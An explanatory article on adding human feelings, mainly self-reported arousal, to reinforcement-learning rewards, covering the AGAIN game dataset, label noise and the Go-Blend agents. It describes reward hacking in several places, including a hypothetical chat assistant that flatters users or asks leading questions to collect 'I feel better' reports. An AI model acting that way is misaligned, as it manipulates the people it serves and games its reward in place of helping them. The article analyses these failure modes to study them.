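# Human feelings as a reinforcement-learning reward: self-reported affect, task reward and what goes wrong when they are mixed

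## Rewards, feelings and the ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. In most applications the reward measures success at a task, such as points in a game or distance driven without a crash. Some researchers and companies have added human feelings to the reward. They have rewarded game-playing programs for the excitement that players report, a simulated car for keeping predicted stress low, and chat assistants for their users' reactions. Psychologists call feeling in this broad sense affect, and the branch of computer science that measures and models it is affective computing.

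Adding a person's feelings to a task reward adds one term to a sum. The designer can't observe a feeling directly, as they can a score, so they have to choose a proxy for it, and every proxy misses something. If the program interacts directly with the person whose feelings count, it can also raise its reward by influencing that person instead of doing the task.

### How a program learns from reward

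*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, explains the basic terms with a thermostat. The thermostat is the agent, the thing that acts. At each step it observes the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within 2°F of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A sensible policy would turn the heater on below 70°F and off at or above it. The agent starts by turning the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the choices that led to reward.

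The agent's target is the return, which adds up the rewards of a whole episode. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that arrive later:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the room is at 65°F, 69°F and 71°F on three successive steps, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and with γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Most environments are partly random, so training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode might go. An agent will therefore accept a poor reward now for better ones later. If the reward includes a person's feelings, a policy that puts them through an unpleasant minute can have a higher return if ten pleasant minutes follow.

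The thermostat's reward doesn't measure anyone's comfort. If the temperature sensor is right beside the heater, a policy can earn the maximum reward by keeping the sensor at 70°F while the far side of the room stays cold. This is usually called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that does not serve the purpose behind it.

### Learning the reward from people

Nobody can write down a formula for many goals, such as a good summary or a graceful backflip, though most people know one when they see it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback addresses this by learning the reward from human judgements. In TAMER, one of the first such systems, people scored an agent's actions as it performed them, and the program learned to predict their scores. Christiano and colleagues (2017) gave people a simpler task using Atari games, in which they watched two short clips of the agent's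 play and picked the better one. Lambert notes that in some domains choosing between clips can work better than direct interaction with the environment.

From such choices a program, the reward model, learns to give every output a score, so that people need not judge each one. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a preference as a noisy sign of an underlying strength. If output A has score r_A and output B has score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

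P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The training program does this by minimising −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all the recorded pairs. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and their units have no relation to points in a game, which causes problems when someone wants to add the two together.

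Developers then train the policy using the reward model's score in place of a reward from the environment. For a language model, this means that it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only a proxy and optimising too hard against it raises the score without improving the answers, a problem called over-optimisation.

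A preference between two clips is a judgement about the clips, while a report such as "I felt tense" describes the person who makes it. The same training setup can use either kind of feedback, with an affect model (a program that predicts what feeling people would report in a given situation) replacing the reward model when the feedback is about feelings. But preferences and feelings don't always match, since a person may well prefer an honest answer that upset them.

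### Arousal and valence

A feeling has to be turned into a number before it can be used in a formula. Most systems that do this draw on *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980), which maps emotions on two axes. The horizontal axis is valence, from unpleasant to pleasant. The vertical axis is arousal, which is how activated a person feels, regardless of pleasantness, from sleepy, calm or bored at the bottom to tense or excited at the top.

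Russell asked 36 students to sort 28 feeling words into eight categories and computed each word's position on a circle from the result. The four words that matter most here landed in four different quadrants:

| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher arousal** | Afraid | Delighted |
| **Lower arousal** | Bored | Calm |

The 36 students did not agree perfectly. Twenty-two put "afraid" under distress and 11 put it under arousal. They split almost evenly between excitement and pleasure for "delighted", and between sleepiness and depression for "bored", but 29 put "calm" under contentment. Russell thinks feeling words in general have no sharp borders and overlap with their neighbours on the circle.

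Sorting words shows how people think about emotion, which need not be how they feel it. For that reason Russell also analysed 343 people's reports of their current state, and these supported the same arrangement. Later evidence mostly points the same way. Mauss and Robinson (2009), in *Measures of emotion*, reviewed reports, bodily responses and behaviour together and found that the bulk of the evidence favours dimensions over separate, discrete emotions. The rival view, that fear, anger and the rest each have their own circuit in the brain, has a long history, and Posner, Russell and Peterson (2005), in *The circumplex model of affect*, wrote against it at length. (Russell is of course defending his own model there.)

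The map appeals to engineers because it can represent a feeling from moment to moment with two numbers, or even one. But this loses detail, since "afraid" and "angry" share a quadrant even though a frightened user and an angry one need quite different treatment.

### Where the label comes from

An arousal or valence score can come from the person's own report, an observer's rating, a physiological measurement, or a computer's estimate. These are easy to confuse because a results table may label them all "emotion".

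Self-report, the person's own statement, is the only direct measure of a feeling. It is also the most common measure of emotion, according to *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, a review of methods. People can report only what they notice, are able to describe and are willing to admit, and they may adjust their answers to fit what they think the study is about or what seems socially acceptable. A self-report can therefore change even when the feeling does not.

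An observer who labels a recording of somebody else can judge only from behaviour and context. Posner and colleagues point out that anxiety can leave no outward trace, and that people can smile or frown with no obvious change in what they feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*, examined the evidence on faces for six common emotions. It concludes that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the link varies across cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. A scowl often expresses something other than an emotion. An observer's label is therefore evidence of how a person appeared, and agreement among several observers does not establish what the person felt.

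Bodily signals look more objective than self-reports, and there is some evidence that they track arousal. In the studies that Posner and colleagues summarise, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and heart-rate acceleration increased with people's ratings of arousal. Valence was linked to facial muscles, with activity in the muscle that pulls the brows together rising with unpleasantness and activity in the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth rising with pleasure. However, the same review cites a meta-analysis that found no specific pattern of heart, skin and similar responses for each basic emotion. A wrist sensor therefore gives a decent hint that its wearer is aroused, but very little information about which emotion they feel.

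A computer's inference starts from one of the other sources. Developers train a program on labelled faces, voices, text or game footage, and the program then predicts labels for new material. Unlike a questionnaire, it can do this every second for millions of people. But a program trained on observers' labels predicts what observers would say, so even if it does this accurately, the gap between appearance and feeling remains. It also adds errors of its own. *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* reports that automated analysis of facial expressions is less accurate on negative expressions than on positive ones. A system that relies on it would therefore tend to miss negative reactions, which are the ones a designer most needs to catch.

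### One reward out of two

The simplest way to make an agent care about a task and a feeling at once is a weighted sum:

mixed reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × affect reward

The affect weight w runs from 0 (only the task counts) to 1 (only the feeling counts). In *Go-Blend Behavior and Affect*, Barthet, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021) used this formula for agents in an arcade game, with game score as the task reward. They scaled both rewards to between 0 and 1 so that neither would dominate.

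Suppose an agent's combined reward is (1 − w) × task reward + w × affect reward, and it can play in only two styles. A careful style earns 0.9 for the task and 0.2 for affect, while a dramatic style earns 0.5 and 0.8. At w = 0.25 the careful style wins by 0.725 to 0.575, and at w = 0.5 the dramatic style wins by 0.65 to 0.55. The two styles tie at w = 0.4, so the agent's behavior changes abruptly there, from careful play at w = 0.39 to dramatic play at w = 0.41.

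Rewards on a common scale can still have unequal influence. Suppose every style of play the agent can adopt earns an affect reward between 0.75 and 0.80, while task rewards range from 0.1 to 0.9. At w = 0.5, affect can change the total by at most 0.025, while the task reward can change it by up to 0.4. The agent will behave almost as if affect were not there, although someone who looks only at the weight will expect an even blend.

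The formula does not define the affect reward, which depends on the designer's aim. Consider an agent that reaches a moment with an arousal value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the aim is to maximise arousal, as the maker of a horror game might want, the affect reward is 0.8. If the aim is to minimise it, as for a nervous passenger in a car, the reward is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A third option is to match a human trace, a record of how people's arousal rose and fell over time. If the trace is at 0.5 at that moment, the agent misses by 0.3 and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Barthet and colleagues chose matching because they wanted game agents that go through the arousal a human player would and can stand in for one when a studio tests a game.

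The last use of the feeling signal is only to guide exploration, where it helps to decide which actions or situations the agent tries during training. Success depends only on the task, so bad labels do less harm in this role. They can waste training time or steer the agent away from a solution it would otherwise have found, but they cannot make a bad result count as a good one.

### Why arousal has no fixed sign

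Choosing whether to maximise or minimise arousal is most of the problem with using it as a reward, because arousal does not distinguish pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. A player who is running from a monster and a player who has just beaten it may both report 0.9, though the first is afraid and the second excited. "Excited" fits the second player better than "delighted" because Russell places excitement about 49 degrees above pure pleasure on the arousal axis, and delight only about 25. An agent rewarded for high arousal receives the same amount from both players. An agent rewarded for low arousal likewise cannot tell a calm passenger from a bored one.

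Measuring the body instead of asking the player does not help. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals*, a review of open datasets, associates excitement and joy with activation of the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. It also associates fear, anger and stress with strong activation of the same system.

A designer could still infer the sign from arousal if arousal and valence were related in a known way, for instance if people enjoyed moderate arousal and disliked extremes. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, counted six different relations that psychologists had proposed or taken for granted over the past century, and judged that the existing evidence did not settle the matter. So the designer has to assume a sign for the setting, for example that arousal in this game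 is fun or that arousal in this car is fear. The assumption may be reasonable, but arousal data cannot confirm it without some measure of valence. Matching a human trace avoids the choice of sign, but the designer must then ask whether the people who produced the trace were having an experience worth copying.

### Recorded feelings and people acted upon

Barthet and colleagues took their arousal values from 112 play sessions in the AGAIN dataset, a collection of game recordings in which players marked their own arousal. To estimate arousal, the program finds the human recording whose game situation is closest to the agent's and uses the arousal value recorded there. The agent's actions cannot change the players' feelings or reports, because the players had finished before the agent started playing.

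An agent of this kind can still go wrong if it reaches situations that no player reached, where even the closest recording is a poor match, or if it exploits a stretch where a player marked arousal carelessly. But these faults are in the labels or in how the program uses them, and a researcher can look for them by going back to the recordings, which have not changed.

When an agent acts on the people whose reports set its reward, it can raise the reward by changing how they feel or by changing only what they report. Suppose a chat assistant earns a point whenever a user says they feel better. It can earn the point by helping with the user's problem. It can also flatter the user, who then really does feel better but still has the problem. Or it can ask "I'm so glad that helped, do you feel better now?", and a polite user will say yes however they feel. The average report can also improve without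 anyone feeling better, if unhappy users leave and stop reporting.

The designer intended only the first of these, but all of them earn the same reward. Better labels are a partial remedy at most. If users reported their feelings perfectly truthfully, leading questions would no longer raise the reward, but flattery still would, because it does make the user feel better. The fault there is in the objective. Training on recorded feelings cannot produce flattery, because there is no user to flatter during training.

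Some systems fall between learning from a fixed record and learning in a closed loop. A company may train a model on reactions it recorded last month, release the model, record this month's reactions and train again. Each round learns from a fixed record, but over several rounds the model shapes the reactions its successor learns from, which makes the process a slow closed loop. Other developers replace the person with a simulated user, usually a language model that states or shows an emotion as the conversation goes on. The simulated user's reports depend on what the agent does, so the agent can learn to manipulate them, although it doesn't affect any real person's feelings until the finished system is released.

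## How arousal reports are collected, and how noisy they are: the AGAIN dataset

In *The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset*, Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021) describe how they built AGAIN, the source of the Go-Blend agents' arousal values. The dataset contains 1,116 sessions and over 37 hours of video, labelled only for arousal. The reliability of an affect reward based on these labels depends on how the players made them and how researchers then processed them.

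### Playing first, marking second

Melhart and colleagues recruited players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They paid each player $10 for 45 to 55 minutes and required only that they had bought a video game. Software or hardware errors destroyed the video or marks of 45 of the 169 people who finished, leaving 124. Their average age was 33, most lived in the United States, and 87% played games daily or weekly.

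Participants first read an on-screen description of arousal as tension, excitement, exhilaration or readiness, with boredom, calm and relaxation at the other end. They then played nine games in random order, each for two minutes, and after each game spent two minutes marking their arousal on a replay of their session. The researchers had built the games for this purpose: three racing games, three shooters and three platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a level. About four times a second, the software also logged details such as the player's health, the opponents in view and the keys pressed.

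For the marking, the team used RankTrace, a tool that runs on the video-labelling web platform PAGAN. As Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2019) describe in *PAGAN*, the video plays in the upper part of the screen, and below it is a cursor that the person moves up when arousal rises and down when it falls. The cursor draws a line, and the whole line stays visible so that people can compare the present moment with earlier ones. The line has no upper or lower limit, so people can always mark a new moment as more arousing than any before it. On a scale from 1 to 10, a player who had marked the first explosion as a 10 could not rate a bigger one higher.

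Players rated their arousal while watching a recording of their session. They could not do this during the game because fast action games demand too much attention and occupy the hands. Researchers call this method stimulated recall, because the recording is supposed to bring the experience back. Melhart and colleagues accept that it can introduce timing errors. One likely cause is that the player now knows how the session ended. Someone who drove calmly into a crash may mark the seconds before it as tense because they can see it coming on the replay. People may also react to the replay itself, and the trace can't be used to separate those reactions from what they felt while playing.

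The marks also arrive late, since a person has to notice a change and then move the cursor. Earlier research cited by the AGAIN team found that one to three seconds is a reasonable approximation of the delay in such tasks, and the team chose one second. If a player's real delay is three seconds, every mark is still two seconds late after the correction. A jolt of fear may then be matched to whatever happened just after its cause.

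Players also habituate, which means they respond less to something as it is repeated. The first enemy to jump out may move the cursor up a long way and the tenth hardly at all. Melhart and colleagues consider it a strength that the trace captures this, since the feelings weaken too. But habituation makes it harder to compute a reward from the game situation, because the same situation can have different arousal values early and late in a session.

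### From a trace to a label

A raw trace is a line in arbitrary units. Melhart and colleagues turned each trace into a series of yes/no labels to train their first models.

They first rescaled the arousal values in each session so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1. They then split the session into three-second windows and averaged the arousal in each, allowing for the one-second delay. If arousal changed by less than 10% of the session's range from one window to the next, they dropped the pair as trivial. Otherwise, they labelled it up or down.

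Suppose a player's raw trace runs from −5 to 15, a range of 20 units. A window that averages 3 becomes 0.40, and if the next one averages 6, it becomes 0.55. The rise of 0.15 is above the threshold, so the label is "up". If the window after that averages 7, it becomes 0.60. That rise of 0.05 is below the threshold, so the pair is dropped.

Of the 40,516 windows in the cleaned dataset, arousal rose in 5,266, fell in 4,046 and stayed within the 10% band in 31,204. The windows in this last group, 77% of the total, count as stable and are not used in training. The remaining windows give about nine labelled changes per two-minute session.

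A stable window can mean that the player was calm, steadily terrified, or had forgotten to move the cursor. The threshold also hides slow changes. If arousal climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over a session of 40 windows, each step is only 2.5% of the range, so every window counts as stable even though the session may have been very exciting.

### The sessions that were removed

Before any of this, the team had removed 121 sessions, or 10.8% of the total, in three steps:

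| Reason for removal | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Too short, too long or fewer than ten marks | 24 |
| Trace close to a flat line | 28 |
| Trace very different from the other sessions' | 69 |

For the last two steps they used dynamic time warping, which compares two lines by stretching or squeezing them in time, so that the same rise still counts as similar if it comes a few seconds later. They removed sessions whose total distance from all the others was more than two standard deviations above the average.

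The researchers found that in some of these atypical sessions, players had struggled with the controls or with a game that slowed down or glitched. In most of them, though, players had marked good and bad events instead of high and low arousal, so they had reported something closer to valence. A player who does this moves the cursor down when an enemy corners them, even though their arousal is probably highest then.

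This mistake matters a lot for a mixed reward because the good events in a game are mostly the ones that earn points. If enough players mark those events as high arousal, the affect reward partly duplicates the task reward, and an agent that seems to balance score against feeling is partly being rewarded twice for score. The filter catches only extreme cases, so a player who followed the instructions for most of a session but occasionally marked successes instead of arousal would probably pass.

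Because the filter assumes that people in similar game situations have roughly similar experiences, it will also discard careful reports from people who really did feel differently. Melhart and colleagues published the raw data alongside the cleaned version, so other researchers can filter it differently.

### Who counts as a reliable annotator

For most kinds of label, a researcher can compare the labels that different annotators gave the same item. If the annotators agree, their labels are reliable, but the labels could still be wrong.

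In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) tested annotators on tasks with known answers. Participants used RankTrace to track the brightness of a green screen for one minute and then the pitch of a tone for another. They then marked how engaging they found 30 one-minute clips of other people playing shooter games. The participants were ten members of the researchers' university and the ten best of 25 Mechanical Turk workers. The university group was more reliable, and the two short tests predicted with up to 80% accuracy whether a person's engagement marks would be reliable.

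AGAIN relied on untrained Mechanical Turk workers, so the result casts doubt on its labels. But the groups in the comparison differed in more than training. The university group worked in one room on the same machine with a researcher present, while the online workers used their own equipment in their own locations. For the engagement clips, annotators were also judged reliable if they were close to their own group's median, and colleagues from one laboratory may agree partly because they share an idea of what engagement is.

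Even this check is impossible in AGAIN, because each player marked only their own sessions. *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (Makantasis, Pinitas and colleagues, 2022) proposed a substitute that compares how each player's labels relate to what was on the screen. The study covered 50 players and the three AGAIN shooters. A neural network reduced each three-second stretch of video to 768 numbers, or features. For each player, the researchers recorded only whether each feature tended to go with higher arousal, lower arousal or neither. These 768 results formed the player's profile, and a standard outlier-detection algorithm picked out the players whose profiles were unlike the rest.

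It flagged 16 of the 50 players in two of the games and 8 in the third. Models trained on the flagged players correctly identified which of two moments had higher arousal only 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on equally small random groups of the remaining players were right 62% to 76% of the time. The researchers then kept only the features that had the same sign for at least 70% of the players, and accuracy for the consistent players reached 67% to 82%.

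Part of this gain comes from the method, which selects people because they fit a common pattern and then measures how well a common pattern fits them. The comparison with equally small groups shows that the flagged players were different, but not whether they were careless or simply felt differently. A player who relaxes when the screen fills with enemies, because shooting is the easy part, would have many signs reversed and still be truthful. An agent trained only on the consistent players gets a clearer signal, but in two of the three games that signal leaves out about a third of the people. If players fall into groups with different arousal traces, modelling each group separately would make more sense, and Makantasis and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

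### Order or amount

Numeric traces are reduced to "up" and "down" labels, despite the lost detail, because of a theory about how people judge their feelings. Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso argued that emotions are ordinal by nature, meaning that people can say which of two moments was more intense much better than they can say how intense either was. According to *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019), they drew on evidence from several fields and concluded that ordinal labels are more valid and reliable and lead to better models. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) attributes the trouble with absolute ratings to people's difficulty in mapping what they feel onto a fixed scale consistently.

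Melhart and colleagues tested the idea when they introduced PAGAN. They had 36 people mark the arousal of three short videos with three tools: RankTrace, which is unbounded, a bounded scale, and a pair of buttons for "more" and "less". People agreed more when they used RankTrace and when the researchers analysed changes in the traces instead of their levels. That supports the ordinal view, although the study was small, with 8 to 14 people for each pairing of video and tool. They also marked videos that somebody else had made, which are easier to agree on than one's own two minutes of play. The same paper cites earlier work in which relative changes in RankTrace traces correlated with bodily signals, but AGAIN recorded no bodily signals, so nobody can repeat that check on its players.

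The drawback of ordinal labels is that people no longer share a scale. After rescaling, every session has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A player who was bored except for a few seconds of being slightly less bored has a 1 in their trace, and so does a player who was very excited. The same problem applies to two sessions by one person, so we can't tell from the data whether the racing games excited people more than the shooters did. An agent that earns a high affect reward has found moments like the peaks of the recorded sessions, but we don't know how aroused the players were at those peaks.

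Ratings can also have advantages over comparisons. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that somebody who compares two bad results can only call them equal, not say that both are bad. They also cite a study in which people found that rating single results took less effort than choosing between pairs. In their own method, which is a compromise, people give ratings such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", but the program uses only the order of the ratings to learn a reward.

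A mixed reward is a weighted sum, so it needs amounts rather than rankings. Researchers who collect arousal as a ranking therefore often end up treating it as a quantity. For example, *Resource-Constrained Affect Modelling via Variance Regularisation Pruning* (Pinitas and Katsifis, 2026) rescales each AGAIN trace to between 0 and 1 and trains a network to predict the rescaled value. This is convenient, but it assumes that a step from 0.2 to 0.4 is the same change in arousal as a step from 0.7 to 0.9, and that it is the same for everyone.

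### How well a program can predict the reports

For each game, Melhart and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple model that combines the votes of many small decision trees, to predict from the game log whether arousal went up or down. They always tested it on players whose data it had not seen. They entered each pair of windows in both orders, so a blind guess would be right half the time. Accuracy ranged from about 58% to 82.5%, depending on the game and on which parts of the log the model could use. It was higher in games such as ApexSpeed and Endless, where the player moves forward automatically and has little to decide. In Shootout, where the player stands still and fires at a growing crowd of enemies, accuracy was about 60% at best.

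Even 50% is a low baseline, because average arousal rises over a session in these games, partly because many of them get harder or faster. In the racing games it levels off after about 30 seconds, probably once the player has overtaken the other cars. The windows with a clear change include 5,266 rises and 4,046 falls, so always predicting a rise would be right 57% of the time without any information about the game. In Shootout it would be right 58% of the time, close to what the models achieved.

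The drift may also explain why Makantasis and colleagues got their best result, 82%, on Shootout, the hardest game for these models. They used video instead of game logs and left out the inconsistent players, but they also compared any two windows in a session, however far apart. In a game that keeps adding enemies, it is easy to tell an early moment from a late one, and the late one usually has the higher arousal. A model can do well on that test and still be poor at telling which of two neighbouring moments was more exciting, which is the ability that would help an agent choose its next action.

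The accuracy figures cover only the 23% of windows with a clear change and are averages over players. Pinitas and Katsifis note that models trained on many people's data often have an acceptable average error but perform far worse for some people than for others.

### What noise does to a mixed reward

Collecting more labels makes their average more stable, but errors in the labels still leave it at the wrong value.

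Suppose that the affect reward is 1 when a label says yes and 0 when it says no, and that a certain style of play truly deserves a yes in a share p of all moments. Each label is flipped at random with probability e. The agent then receives a yes either when the true answer was yes and the label survived, or when it was no and the label flipped:

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

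Now compare two styles of play. The first e is the same for both and disappears when one subtracts them:

observed difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

With no errors the factor is 1, and with e = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses and the factor is 0. More data gives a more precise estimate of the shrunken difference and does nothing to restore it. If affect were the whole reward, this would not change which style is best, because the better style still comes out ahead as long as e is below 0.5. In a mixed reward the task term stays at full size while the affect term shrinks, so the agent behaves as if the designer had chosen a lower affect weight:

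effective weight = w(1 − 2e) / (1 − 2ew)

To roughly estimate the size of the effect, we can treat every wrong prediction by the AGAIN models as a random flip. The best accuracy, 82.5%, gives e = 0.175, and the worst, 58%, gives e = 0.42. The table applies these error rates to an affect weight of 0.5. Its last row covers the earlier example of the careful and dramatic styles, which tied at a weight of 0.4.

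| | No errors | e = 0.175 | e = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor (1 − 2e) | 1 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Effective weight when the designer sets 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Weight at which the two styles tie | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

At a weight of 0.5, even the lower of the two error rates is just enough to switch the agent from the dramatic style to the careful one. At the higher rate, the designer would have to raise the weight above 0.81 to get the dramatic style back. The switch is caused by poor labels, but someone who saw only the agent's behaviour might conclude that feelings have little influence on it.

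A designer who knows e can correct for this by dividing the affect reward by (1 − 2e). This also magnifies the random scatter, so the agent needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much experience to detect the same difference. That is about 2.4 times as much for e = 0.175 and 39 times as much for e = 0.42.

### When the errors are not random

Real labelling errors are systematic. Players who mark successes instead of arousal are wrong in the same direction every time, and so is a model that has learned to predict higher arousal later in a session. The calculation above holds only if the error rate is the same for every style of play. If it differs, the agent can get more reward by playing in a style whose errors raise its score.

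Suppose two styles are equally exciting, and the correct label for each is yes half the time. The model labels the first style perfectly. The second style fills the screen with explosions, and the model wrongly labels yes in 40% of the moments where the correct label is no. The observed share of yes labels for the second style is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the agent earns 0.2 more reward for it even though the explosions add no excitement. This is reward hacking caused by label errors, and raising the affect weight to compensate for noise would make it worse.

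Replacing human annotators with language models would make labels much cheaper, but it introduces systematic errors of this kind. Melhart, Barthet and Yannakakis (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?*, gave six models pairs of frames from one-minute clips of 20 shooter games and asked whether engagement had gone up or down. The human labels came from five viewers per clip, who marked their own engagement as they watched. The best set-up, OpenAI's GPT-4o with a few worked examples, averaged 0.60 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to the "up" and "down" cases. The researchers compare this with 0.37 for a baseline that always gives the more common answer, which scores badly because it never gives the rarer one. Random guessing would score close to 0.5, so 0.60 is a modest result. Newer models may well do better.

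The models also tended to score higher on games with bright, stylised graphics, such as Borderlands 3, than on games with dark, realistic ones, though the differences between games were not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, a reward based on such labels would be more accurate in some visual settings than in others, which would let an agent gain reward from the errors. The models also predict what viewers of a clip felt, which may differ from what the player felt.

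People who label carefully can also disagree for good reasons. In January 2026, Kharyal and colleagues reported a study in which eight people rated short runs by two simulated robots, 100 ratings per robot. Each person chose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to runs that had earned similar rewards in the simulation. Their ratings were of movement, not feelings, but both are hard to interpret in the same way. A difference could be a mistake, a shift in the person's standards between the first rating and the hundredth, or a real preference about movement that the simulation's reward ignores. The researchers lean towards the last explanation, and robots trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on error-free simulated ones. They could make that comparison because the simulation has its own reward,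 whereas in AGAIN the player's trace is the only record of what the player felt.

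## Game agents that match human arousal while playing for points: Go-Blend

Barthet and colleagues built Go-Blend in 2021 by adding an affect reward to Go-Explore, a search algorithm for games where points are hard to find. Its agents learn from the recorded AGAIN traces. In the first experiment, an agent that pressed keys at random scored almost as high on affect as the human players.

### How Go-Explore searches

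*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) presents Go-Explore, a method designed for tasks with sparse or deceptive rewards. If a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a coffee machine, the reward is sparse, and the robot may wander for a very long time without earning anything. If it earns more the closer it gets, the reward can be deceptive, because it can lead the robot into a dead end beside the machine.

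They blamed the failures of earlier algorithms on two problems. In detachment, an algorithm loses track of a promising place after leaving to explore another. In derailment, random actions on the way back keep it from reaching the place again. An agent that makes a random move 5% of the time completes a route of 100 exact moves without a slip in only about 0.6% of attempts.

Go-Explore avoids both by keeping an archive of game states, each stored with the list of actions that led to it. It repeatedly picks a state from the archive, returns to it (usually by loading it like a saved game), explores from there for a few moves, and adds any new states to the archive. Because a game has far too many states to store, similar ones share a single slot, called a cell. When the search reaches a cell already in the archive, it keeps whichever route has the higher reward, or the shorter one if the rewards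 are equal.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, against 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm and 4,753 for an average human. Go-Explore's score comes after a second phase, robustification, which trains a policy to follow the best routes even when the game varies. The Go-Blend studies of 2021 and 2022 left this phase out. Their agents are lists of key presses that work in a fixed version of a game, where the same obstacles appear at the same moments every time.

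### Borrowed arousal

The first test used Endless, a game in which a character runs to the right along two lanes. The player switches lanes to collect coins and attacks obstacles to clear them. A collision deducts ten points, and the character speeds up every ten seconds. A cell records which lane the character is in and whether each lane has an item or an obstacle near, at middle distance or far away. The task reward is the score divided by the highest possible score.

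The affect reward needs two arousal values at every step, and both come from the players. The agent's own value, h, is the arousal that a player reported in the recorded moment most like the agent's current situation. The target, a, is the average arousal of all players at the same second of the session. Over n observations,

affect reward = (1/n) × Σ (1 − |h − a|)

Suppose that 60 seconds in, the agent is about to hit an obstacle. The closest match in the human data is a moment 25 seconds into one player's session, when that player reported an arousal of 0.7. If the players' average arousal at second 60 is 0.6, the agent is off by 0.1 and scores 0.9 for that moment. If it scores 0.8 and 0.7 for the next two, its affect reward over the three is their average, 0.8.

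The 0.7 is the arousal reported by a person in a similar situation at a different time; the agent itself feels nothing. The target depends only on the time elapsed. A collision at second 60 therefore earns exactly as much as a coin at second 60 if the players in the matching moments reported the same arousal. Averaging over the whole session also makes each moment count for less as the game goes on. By the hundredth observation, one more can change the average by at most 0.01.

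### A random player with a high affect score

Barthet and colleagues ran the search five times for each of five affect weights. In each run, the search returned to a saved state 4,000 times and took up to 20 random actions each time. They also tested an agent that pressed keys at random throughout.

| | Task reward | Affect reward |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 (score only) | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| w = 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
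| w = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| w = 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| w = 1 (arousal only) | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Random key presses | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Human players | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The blend appears to work well at w = 0.75, where the agent plays about as well as a person and its arousal trace is about as close to the human average as a person's. Barthet and colleagues conclude that their agents can play well and also "feel" as humans would in a given game state.

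An affect score of around 0.75 is no evidence that an agent has learned anything about arousal, because the random agent also scores 0.75. That is only 0.02 below the humans and higher than the agents at w = 0, 0.25 and 0.5, even though the random agent runs into so many obstacles that its penalties cancel nearly all its points. Only the agent trained on arousal alone scored clearly higher on affect than the random agent.

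Part of the reason is that the formula gives fairly high scores even to poor matches. If the target stayed at 0.5 and an agent's arousal values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no relation to the game, the agent would miss by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. The real target rises over the session, so the exact match with the random agent's score is a coincidence. Barthet and colleagues add two reasons specific to their set-up. Endless offers few choices, so all the agents passed through much the same situations, and the program searched only a small subset of the sessions for matches to save computing time. Both would keep the borrowed arousal values within a narrow range whatever the agent did. They call the task "overly easy" and suggest a reward based on rises and falls in arousal, which would suit the ordinal labels better.

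Human players score 0.77 rather than 1 because individuals differ from the average player, by 0.23 at a typical moment. An agent can score higher by staying closer to the average than real people do, so a score of 0.79 doesn't make it more human.

### Nominal and effective weight

Both rewards in Go-Blend run from 0 to 1, but the six agents in the table differ much less in affect reward, which ranges from 0.72 to 0.79, than in task reward, which ranges from 0.03 to 0.79.

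At w = 0.75, moving from the worst affect score to the best adds 0.75 × 0.07 = 0.05 to the mixed reward. Moving from the worst task score to the best adds 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.19. So the task has over three times as much influence as affect, at a weight that appears to favour affect by three to one. An effective weight makes the comparison general:

effective weight = (w × affect span) / (w × affect span + (1 − w) × task span)

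This is the same formula as for noisy labels, with the ratio of the two spans in place of 1 − 2e. A nominal weight of 0.5 gives an effective weight of 0.08, and 0.75 gives 0.22. The two rewards balance at about w = 0.92, between the last two weights that Barthet and colleagues tried. Task reward falls from 0.69 to 0.25 between those same two weights.

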